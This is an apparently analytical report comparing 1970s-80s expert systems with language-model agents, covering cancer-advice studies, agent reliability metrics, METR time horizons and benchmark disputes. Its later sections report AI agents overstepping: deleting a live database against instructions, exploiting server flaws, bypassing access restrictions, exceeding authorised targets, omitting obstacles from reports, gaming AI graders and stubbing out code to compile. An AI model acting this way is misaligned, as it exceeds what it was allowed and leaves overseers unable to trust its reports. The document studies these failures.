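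Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, asked the model for advice about the same patient more than once, which earlier comparisons had often not done. They used 242 consecutive gynaecological cancer cases from a hospital in Turkey. A researcher who did not know the tumour board's decisions wrote a standard summary of each case and entered it into ChatGPT-5 in three separate conversations on the same day.

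Two oncologists rated the recommendations without knowing which came from the board. The board scored about 94 out of 100 and ChatGPT-5 about 90. Yet ChatGPT-5 gave the same core recommendation all three times for only 37 percent of patients. For the rest, its answers differed most often on drug treatment, followed by surgery. They were less consistent for advanced cancers than for early ones, and even less consistent for patients who might need new drugs.

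Some of these differences may have been between two acceptable treatments, which would explain why the ratings stayed high. A doctor who asked only once still could not tell that the next answer might be different. MYCIN did not have this problem, because its rules always gave the same result for the same facts.

One remedy is to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* reports a small test with three runs for each of 30 cases. The majority answer fully followed German guidelines in 21 cases, including all ten patients with the earliest stage of cancer, but showed major departures from them in five.

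Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *OpenTumorBoard*. They collected 611 real cases from YouTube recordings of tumour boards and asked models to simulate the whole discussion and reach a conclusion. The best of 14 models scored 2.78 out of 5 for agreement with the board's decision, though a second tumour board would probably not have scored 5 either. Nine models that anyone can download also answered single questions from the meetings. The best scored 3.43, and between 5.6 and 43.5 percent of answers contained critical errors, depending on the model. Another language model did the scoring.

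These comparisons used real patients, but they measured agreement with experts or the experts' opinion of the advice, and agreement was a flawed measure for Watson too. A much cruder program can also score well on it. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of liver, pancreatic and bile duct cancers, found agreement of roughly 60 to 70 percent on 107 decisions. The board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of them. If agreement meant choosing the same type of treatment, a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have scored 72 percent.

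Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, also looked at survival, using the records of 13,614 Korean patients with liver cancer. Survival is closer to what matters, but the study has the same weakness as the survival studies of Watson, because doctors had already treated the patients.

A better test of whether a model adds anything is to show its advice to a board that has just made a decision. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* reports such a trial with 17 patients and two fairly small models. The board substantially improved its plan for one of the 17 patients, after reading in a model's advice that a follow-up examination had not yet taken place.

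### Which of Watson's faults remain

The Texas project failed to read treatment histories accurately but was good at suggesting treatments. Language models seem to have the opposite strengths. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, which used data from at least four institutions, clinicians rated the models' case summaries 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5 on average, but rated their recommendations only 2.0 to 3.6.

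Adapting advice to local conditions has also become much easier. Penda did it by writing Kenyan guidelines and details of its own clinics into the model's instructions, without retraining it. Some of Penda's clinicians still complained that the advice did not fit Kenyan guidelines or the drugs they had.

Other faults are familiar from earlier systems. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 72 real cases, and oncologists found wrong or missing recommendations, outdated claims, citation errors and overconfidence. Several studies found that models did worse on advanced cancers, where good advice is harder to find. As with Watson, there is no evidence that patients live longer or recover more often. Language models also give widely varying answers to the same question, which the old rule-based programs did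 not do.

People use the technology anyway. MYCIN's builders wanted specialists to approve of 90 percent of its advice before letting doctors use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health to the public before any independent safety evaluation had appeared. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites OpenAI figures that about 40 million American adults use it for health advice each day. That number is more likely to be worldwide, because the estimate for American adults over a whole month was one in six, or about 45 million people. Even so, it is far more use than Watson for Oncology ever had.

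Chatbots spread more easily because no hospital has to buy them, connect them to its records or persuade its doctors to cooperate. They are also cheap; the model in the Kenyan trial cost about four cents per patient. Someone with a worrying symptom at night can get an answer within seconds, when the alternative may be a search engine or no advice at all. Many people evidently find this useful, but they usually cannot tell whether the answer was right, so the number of users is poor evidence of how reliable the advice is.

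## How reliable language-model agents are

A doctor who gets three different answers from ChatGPT can still choose the treatment, but a language-model agent may issue a refund or delete a file before anyone checks. In 2025 a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University cite it as one of several agents that seemed capable in testing and then failed in use. They measured reliability separately from test scores to find out whether agents become more reliable as their scores rise.

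### Twelve measures of reliability

The researchers devised twelve measures to cover the four parts of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

The most important measure of consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Other measures compare the steps it takes and the resources it uses. An agent that answers the same request with three tool calls one day and 47 the next is hard to budget for, even if it succeeds both times.

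Robustness is an agent's ability to keep working correctly despite changes that should make no difference. A tool may fail for a moment, a database may return its columns in a new order, or a customer may word a request differently. The researchers imagine a travel agent program that books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM".

Predictability is how useful an agent's stated confidence is. The confidence should match the agent's success rate, which is called calibration, and it should be higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. An agent can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and always reports that it is 70 percent sure is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which results to check. The researchers measure the second part by pairing every success with every failure and calculating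 the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. An agent that assigned confidence at random would score one half on average. Watson was good at both parts on *Jeopardy!* clues.

Safety here is a narrow measure that combines how often an agent breaks a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount, with how much harm this does. The researchers left it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still score high.

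Most of the reliability scores compare each agent with itself, to keep accuracy from affecting the results. If an agent solves 80 tasks as originally worded and 72 after someone rewords them, its score for coping with new wording is 72/80, or 0.9. A much weaker agent that drops from 40 to 36 gets the same score.

### The same task five times

The measure of outcome consistency starts with *p*, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The score is:

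outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2*p* - 1)²

| Success rate on a task (*p*) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 - 1)² | 0 |
| 0.9 | (1.8 - 1)² | 0.64 |
| 1 | (2 - 1)² | 1 |

The formula comes from the variance of a single attempt, *p*(1 - *p*), a standard measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. The variance is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 - 4*p*(1 - *p*), which equals (2*p* - 1)².

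Two agents with 60 percent accuracy can get very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 tasks in 100 and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60 percent chance of success on each task scores 0.04.

An agent with a 90 percent success rate is more dependable when users need only one of several attempts to succeed than when they need every attempt to succeed. If it makes five independent attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success is 1 - 0.1⁵, or 99.999 percent, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

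The first figure matters when results are easy to check. A programmer with good automated tests can run the agent five times and keep a version that passes, and a mathematician can do the same with proofs that software can verify. The second figure matters to an airline whose agent handles the same request from five customers, because each customer gets one attempt and there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them gets the wrong result.

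An agent that always fails at a task also gets a consistency score of 1. If a better model succeeds at that task half the time, it scores 0, although most people would prefer it. The consistency score can therefore stay flat even when models make real progress on hard tasks.

### What fifteen models did

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two existing benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, work with files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's group used only the other 26.

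Each agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's output, so any differences between attempts came from sources such as rounding and the load on the server. They also gave each agent five rewordings of every task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed the format of its data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

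Overall reliability improved only a little over the 24 months. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because the airline tasks are more structured. The separate measures moved very differently:

| Measure | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Clearly better |
| Following rules | Clearly better, with fewer violations |
| Coping with failed tools and new formats | Most models were already close to the maximum |
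| Coping with reworded instructions | Modestly better, with large differences between models |
| Telling successes from failures | Generally better on airline tasks, no better or worse on GAIA |
| Outcome consistency | Low throughout, with little improvement |

Newer models estimate their overall failure rate more accurately, but on GAIA they are no better at identifying which attempts failed. A doctor supervising such an agent would still not know which cases to check. The agents also reported their confidence only after finishing a task, which would be too late to stop a mistaken payment.

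It seems strange that most models handled a broken tool well but many had trouble with a reworded request. The tests may partly explain this, since they covered only some of the faults and format changes that agents meet in practice.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so they vary more from run to run. Another possible reason is that a small model that always fails at a hard task gets a perfect consistency score on it.

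On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations were rare, but an airline that deals with thousands of customers a day would still see some.

The study is small, with only 26 airline tasks, so each one counts for almost 4 percent of the airline result. The researchers tried only one agent set-up (the way the model is given its tools and instructions) per benchmark, and a different one might have been more reliable. The language model that judged rule-breaking can also make mistakes. Using only five attempts per task makes the agents look slightly more consistent than they are, because an agent with a true success rate of 50 percent will often succeed in four or five attempts, or in one or none, by chance. On average it would score 0.2 for outcome consistency, not 0.

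The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger ones. The results are good evidence that capability rose faster than reliability up to mid-2026, but they can't show whether that is still true.

### Whether capability brings reliability with it

An agent that succeeded at every task would be perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence would always be justified. One could therefore argue that reliability is a by-product of capability and needs no separate measurement.

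In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection for a perfect agent but call it "practically vacuous", because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. Until agents are perfect, two models with the same accuracy can differ as much as the clinic's two dosing programs. A model may also do well on a benchmark and then much worse when someone slightly changes the input.

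On any fixed set of tasks, a model that keeps getting more accurate must eventually become consistent in its outcomes, so "vacuous" is too strong, at least for outcome consistency. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2*a* - 1)². That minimum is 0.04 at 60 percent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent.

Once people can trust an agent with small jobs, they try it on bigger ones, where it is unreliable again. How much this unreliability matters depends on whether a person reviews the work. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer usually reads the code before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant but unacceptable when no one checks its work.

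### The length of task that agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how the range of tasks that AI agents can manage grows. It gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 80 percent figure is more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without review.

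The table shows some of METR's estimates. Those for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR used a larger set of tasks for the other two models, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
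| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

In about three years, the 50 percent horizon grew roughly 200-fold and the 80 percent horizon roughly 100-fold. This supports the view that reliability improves with capability, since newer agents usually complete some tasks that GPT-4 would usually have failed.

METR describes the trends in the 50 percent and 80 percent time horizons as very similar in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and expects similar trends at higher success rates. Up to GPT-5, the 50 percent horizon was about five or six times as long as the 80 percent one. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about 14 times as long, which could mean that agents had begun to complete some very long tasks without becoming equally dependable on shorter ones.

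The rise in the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon could also be noise. METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the model's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the agents had nearly exhausted the available tasks, few of which were very long. If the true 50 percent horizon were 5.3 hours and the 80 percent horizon were still about one hour, the ratio would be back to about five.

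Many uses would require a success rate well above 80 percent. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curves to 99 percent gives about 30 seconds for GPT-5 and about nine seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer and better model is unlikely to be less dependable on the simplest tasks, so METR is right not to extend the curves that far.

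The 80 percent horizon also doesn't measure consistency. It could describe an agent that always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth, or one that has an 80 percent chance on each. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency on these tasks was at least 0.67. A user who learned which tasks GPT-5 reliably completes could depend on it for some of this work, even though its 50 percent horizon might suggest an even chance of success on each task.

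*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a major update METR published in November 2026, covers more recent models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are presumably for a 50 percent success rate, as METR's headline numbers usually are.

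Two outside analysts have checked the reliability of such figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in the 80 percent horizon, from seconds to 20 minutes, was probably easier than later growth will be.

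### Real work and tasks that need judgement

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can score the results. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

The November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when software can check its answers, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, was not surprised by the result.

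In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how well its agents do its researchers' work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at about 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Such large differences are useful to know because a researcher can hand over the checks and keep the difficult coding.

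The contrast with METR's figures is even greater at 80 percent success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation puts the 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal figures about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

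Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because the 26.7 hours is not a measurement and real work includes tasks that are impossible or poorly described. If a fifth of the tasks people give an agent were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80 percent. But the companies' figures show that an agent's record on well-defined tasks is a poor guide to how much of a researcher's work it can do unsupervised.

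In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its capabilities index.

### Agents that overstep

Most of the failures described so far are failures to do the job. A capable agent can also fail by doing something it should not in order to finish the job.

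Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case involving its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

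Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. A Korean summary for software developers, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), explains that in most of the cases, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures.

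The report gives examples but no failure rate, so we can't tell from it how often Claude oversteps. But it does show one way capability can make an agent less safe. A weaker agent would have given up at a locked page because it would not have found a way around the lock. Anyone who counted only finished tasks would have scored the stronger agent higher for getting in.

These cases are consistent with the Princeton finding that newer models follow rules better, because the airline test checked four specific rules, such as verifying a customer's identity. Anthropic thought some of its cases might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated which actions were allowed and which systems were off limits. But it acknowledged that clearer instructions could only be part of the solution, because people give agents vague tasks every day.

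Developers can reduce some kinds of overstepping quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI based the test on a known incident, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of overstepping that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic's cases came up during ordinary work such as searching the web and filling in forms.

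## What the old systems and today's agents share, and where the comparison fails

The table sets three of the old systems beside language-model agents.

| | MYCIN | XCON | Watson for Oncology | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Specialists' rules | Rules from Digital's experts and a parts database | Cases that doctors at one hospital labelled | Enormous collections of text, then feedback on answers |
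| Breadth | Meningitis and blood infections | One company's computers | 13 cancers | Most subjects people write about |
| Outside familiar cases | Plausible but incomplete advice | Faulty layouts | Advice unsuited to the patient or country | Often good, sometimes thrown by a change of wording |
| Sense of its own limits | Poorly calibrated certainty factors | Relied on people to spot errors | Three colour groups | Better calibrated than before, but weak at picking out failures |
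| How people tested it | Ten difficult cases, blinded | 50 recent orders, then daily use | Mostly agreement with doctors | Benchmarks, some trials, daily use |
| Upkeep | Out of date within about five years | More than 50 person-years by 1986 | New training cases when guidelines changed | New models from the developer, new instructions from users |
| Who caught errors | Its builders and outside critics | Technical editors and technicians | Treating doctors and IBM staff | Users, automatic tests, other models |
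| Extent of use | No routine use | All VAX-11 orders in the US | 230 hospitals, according to IBM | More than a billion people use AI |
| Rate of improvement | Retired in 1978 | 750 to 6,200 rules in about seven years | Seven cancers in nearly six years | From under 1 to 100 percent on one benchmark in eight months |

XCON is the only one of the three old systems that became dependable. It was also the only one whose output got a physical check, when technicians built the computers.

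### Tests that were kinder than use

People selected or prepared the cases given to these older systems. MYCIN worked from summaries that people had written, INTERNIST-I's developers dropped 23 of their 42 cases, and two trained doctors in Bangalore prepared the patients' data for Watson. Chatbots and agents have also been tested on prepared material. In the Oxford-led study, the models did much better on the written scenarios than the people who consulted them, and METR's tasks for agents are tidier than most jobs.

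These cases have a common cause. A test needs problems with known answers, each described clearly enough for every contestant to work from the same facts. This leaves out the work of finding the facts, which can be a large part of the real job. Tests also tend to omit rare problems. Bobrow and colleagues noted in 1986 that it is hard to get test cases for a problem that comes up only once every six months. This is the strongest similarity because none of it depends on whether the system uses rules or a language model.

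Some tests have been realistic, but such tests are slower and cost more. Digital tested XCON on real orders and got a fair idea of how often the system would go wrong in the factories. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult followed real patients in working clinics.

### Agreement with experts taken for benefit

Watson for Oncology is the clearest example of mistaking agreement with doctors for accuracy. The MD Anderson team made the same mistake with the hospital's own doctors, and most comparisons of language models with tumour boards have this weakness too.

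Outside cancer care, the older systems have a better record. MYCIN's evaluators checked whether the drugs it chose would have worked against the microbe, a *Jeopardy!* answer was right or wrong regardless of who agreed with it, and XCON's layouts had to fit into a real cabinet. The mistake is therefore mainly a risk in fields where it takes months or years to find out who was right. We can learn little from it about an agent that writes software.

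Developers often use one language model to grade another, however, which creates a new version of this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Like concordance, a high mark from such a grader measures agreement with a judge that can be wrong.

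### Weak warning of error

MYCIN's certainty factors did not match how often it was right, and Watson for Oncology sometimes displayed studies that did not support its advice. But Watson's confidence on *Jeopardy!* clues was close to its actual success rate, and INTERNIST-I gave fewer definite wrong diagnoses than the doctors it was compared with. Systems could therefore give good warnings that an answer might be wrong long before language models existed. Watson's warnings depended on thousands of old clues with known answers, and few jobs have a similar record to draw on.

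Newer agents are better calibrated, but not always better at recognizing which of their attempts failed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a related fault from November 2026. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a company's annual sales from four quarterly files, but one file is missing. If the agent reports the gap, the user can find the file in a minute. But if it presents the three-quarter total as the annual total without mentioning the gap, the user gets a wrong number that looks complete. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made such omissions much less common. Adding instructions is a far easier repair than MYCIN's certainty factors would have needed, since those were part of its basic design.

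### Claims that ran ahead of the evidence

The market forecasts of the 1980s and IBM's promises for Watson both went well beyond what anyone had shown. But INTERNIST-I's developers wrote that the system was not reliable enough for clinical use, and XCON's spokesmen worked hard to keep expectations low.

AI companies today also lead with their best figures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told customers that they could delegate tasks with greater confidence in the model's judgement. It also announced a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9 percent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but only 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard one. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness,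 not the model*, also counted five metrics that changed after the launch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had got an early look at the model.

A claim made without enough evidence can still be true, so this similarity is a good reason to wait for outside tests but only a weak reason to predict failure. Outside test results also come sooner now. ARC Prize published both scores in the week of the launch, whereas IBM was selling Watson for Oncology before it had completed any study of the product's effect on patients. This is partly because a puzzle game is much quicker to score than a cancer treatment.

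### Knowledge that nobody writes down as rules

Bobrow and colleagues called common sense a tar pit. They advised companies not to build expert systems for certain problems, including those that involve complicated spatial models, complex causes or sequences of events, or understanding English or what people intend.

Language models can now do much of what is on this list, because they learn from an enormous range of text and nobody has to foresee each fact. They would have little trouble with Lenat's rule about asking patients whether they have a disease, since people have written plenty about patients who lie, forget or misunderstand. This removes a main cause of the old programs' brittleness and much of the case for treating expert systems as a precedent.

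Broad data also offers some protection against the blind spots of a single expert. The oil-services company Schlumberger built an expert system called the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements from boreholes. Late in the project, its developers learned that the expert behind the first rules worked in a very different style from a number of others in the field. Watson for Oncology had a similar weakness because its advice on each cancer relied on only one or two doctors.

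But a model that learns from text may also lack the practical knowledge that experts find too obvious to publish. Someone still has to notice the gap, but filling it takes much less work than it used to, because a user can often do it with a few sentences of instructions, as Penda did with its local guidelines.

### One model for many fields

Expert systems had to be improved one field at a time, because a better rule about circuit boards did nothing for MYCIN. A new language model can bring gains in many fields at once, although the gains are uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark. It scored only 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, but that was up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it took about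 half as long per task.

Agents that share a model also share its faults and are exposed to its supplier's troubles. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls a period when nobody could use Anthropic's Fable model because of US export controls. Digital ran XCON itself, so it did not face this risk.

### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

Expert systems did worst on problems that nobody had prepared them for. ARC-AGI-3 consists entirely of such problems. Each one is a simple turn-based game whose rules and goal the player has to discover by trying things (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games require no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

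The scores below come from the benchmark paper, ARC Prize's *Results*, and its report on GPT-6 Astra, except the 70.3 percent score, which Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | under 1% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
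| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward from one request to the next only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit.

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but did badly at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled when OpenAI switched on two memory settings. The model then finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

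For once, the test had been harsher than ordinary use, where customers can switch these settings on. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as allowing general settings that are open to every customer, but ruling out set-ups built for the benchmark. Constantin's title, which credits Astra's score to the set-up and not the model, therefore goes too far. Even without the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 had two months earlier.

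Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games before the launch. With the adapted set-up, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage here.

These results are strong evidence that the best models are not brittle in the way MYCIN was, but weaker evidence that they are reliable. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Performance also depended heavily on configuration. Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard set-up, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it, but never fell below 96.7 percent with the adapted one. A company that configures an agent badly could get much worse work than the published score suggests.

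Progress also doesn't reach every model at once. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, scored 89 percent on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and 2.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A customer who chooses a cheaper model may get one that performs much closer to the March scores.

### How tests can make a fallible worker dependable

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the job took 11 days. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026).

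Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide for the other agents. This was a form of knowledge engineering, but in ordinary English and much faster. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

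At first, the compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced some of the faulty functions with placeholders, which compiled but did not do what the functions were meant to do. Sumner had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop this.

Bun's own tests then exposed many of the remaining faults. On one Linux system, Bun had about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version only after every test passed on all six platforms. He also checked by hand that the agents had not skipped any tests.

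A good test can make an agent's accepted work much more reliable than its drafts. Suppose an agent gets 10 percent of its drafts wrong, and a test catches 95 percent of the faulty drafts without rejecting any good ones. The agent tries again whenever a draft fails. Out of 1,000 drafts, 900 good ones and five faulty ones pass, so about 0.6 percent of the accepted work is wrong (5 out of 905). With the same agent error rate, a test that catches only half of the faulty drafts lets 50 through, and about 5 percent of the accepted work is wrong.

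Errors get through where the tests do not cover them. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. One occurred because a line that updated a list the program needed was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished software, so the feature worked in the developers' debugging version but broke in the version for customers.

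Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so outside evidence is useful. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files, which supports Sumner's statement that the translation was already in everyday use. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is more critical. He recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Sumner's early habit of moving fast had led to mediocre engineering. If so, some of the improvement in the new version may come from fixing avoidable faults in the old one.

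Digital's technical editors checked XCON's output much as the tests checked the translation of Bun, but a person had to look at every order, whereas software can repeat the 60,000 tests as often as needed. People still had to write those tests, so much of the work that made the translation dependable was done before the 11 days began.

### Work that has no such test

Doctors cannot treat the same cancer patient twice to see whether another drug would have worked better, and running an agent again does not reverse a payment it has already sent. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A shop owner who followed it might not discover the mistake until an inspector visited.

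With more than a billion people using AI, developers can collect far more feedback than IBM got from a few hundred hospitals, but the value of that feedback depends on whether users can recognise a mistake. A programmer can see that code has crashed, whereas a patient who gets a plausible but wrong answer may thank the chatbot, and a developer who trains on such reactions would be rewarding the error. At Digital, an engineer investigated each report and decided whether XCON had been wrong. A developer could learn more about medical errors from a few hundred reports checked this way than from a million grateful replies.

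### A different kind of brittleness

Some researchers think language models are brittle in their own way. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents that recover well from a broken tool may still fail when a request is reworded slightly, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". MYCIN's worst failures lay outside its subject, so a careful user could hope to learn where the subject ended. A failure that depends on wording can occur in the middle of a familiar task, and it is much harder to write a rule for avoiding it.

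Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants, a fault he had thought was in the past. The 1986 list of tasks to keep away from expert systems also included understanding people's intentions. Marcus thinks GPT-6 Astra looks impressive but says the key question is how robust its abilities are. He expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks and to do best where someone can verify the answer.

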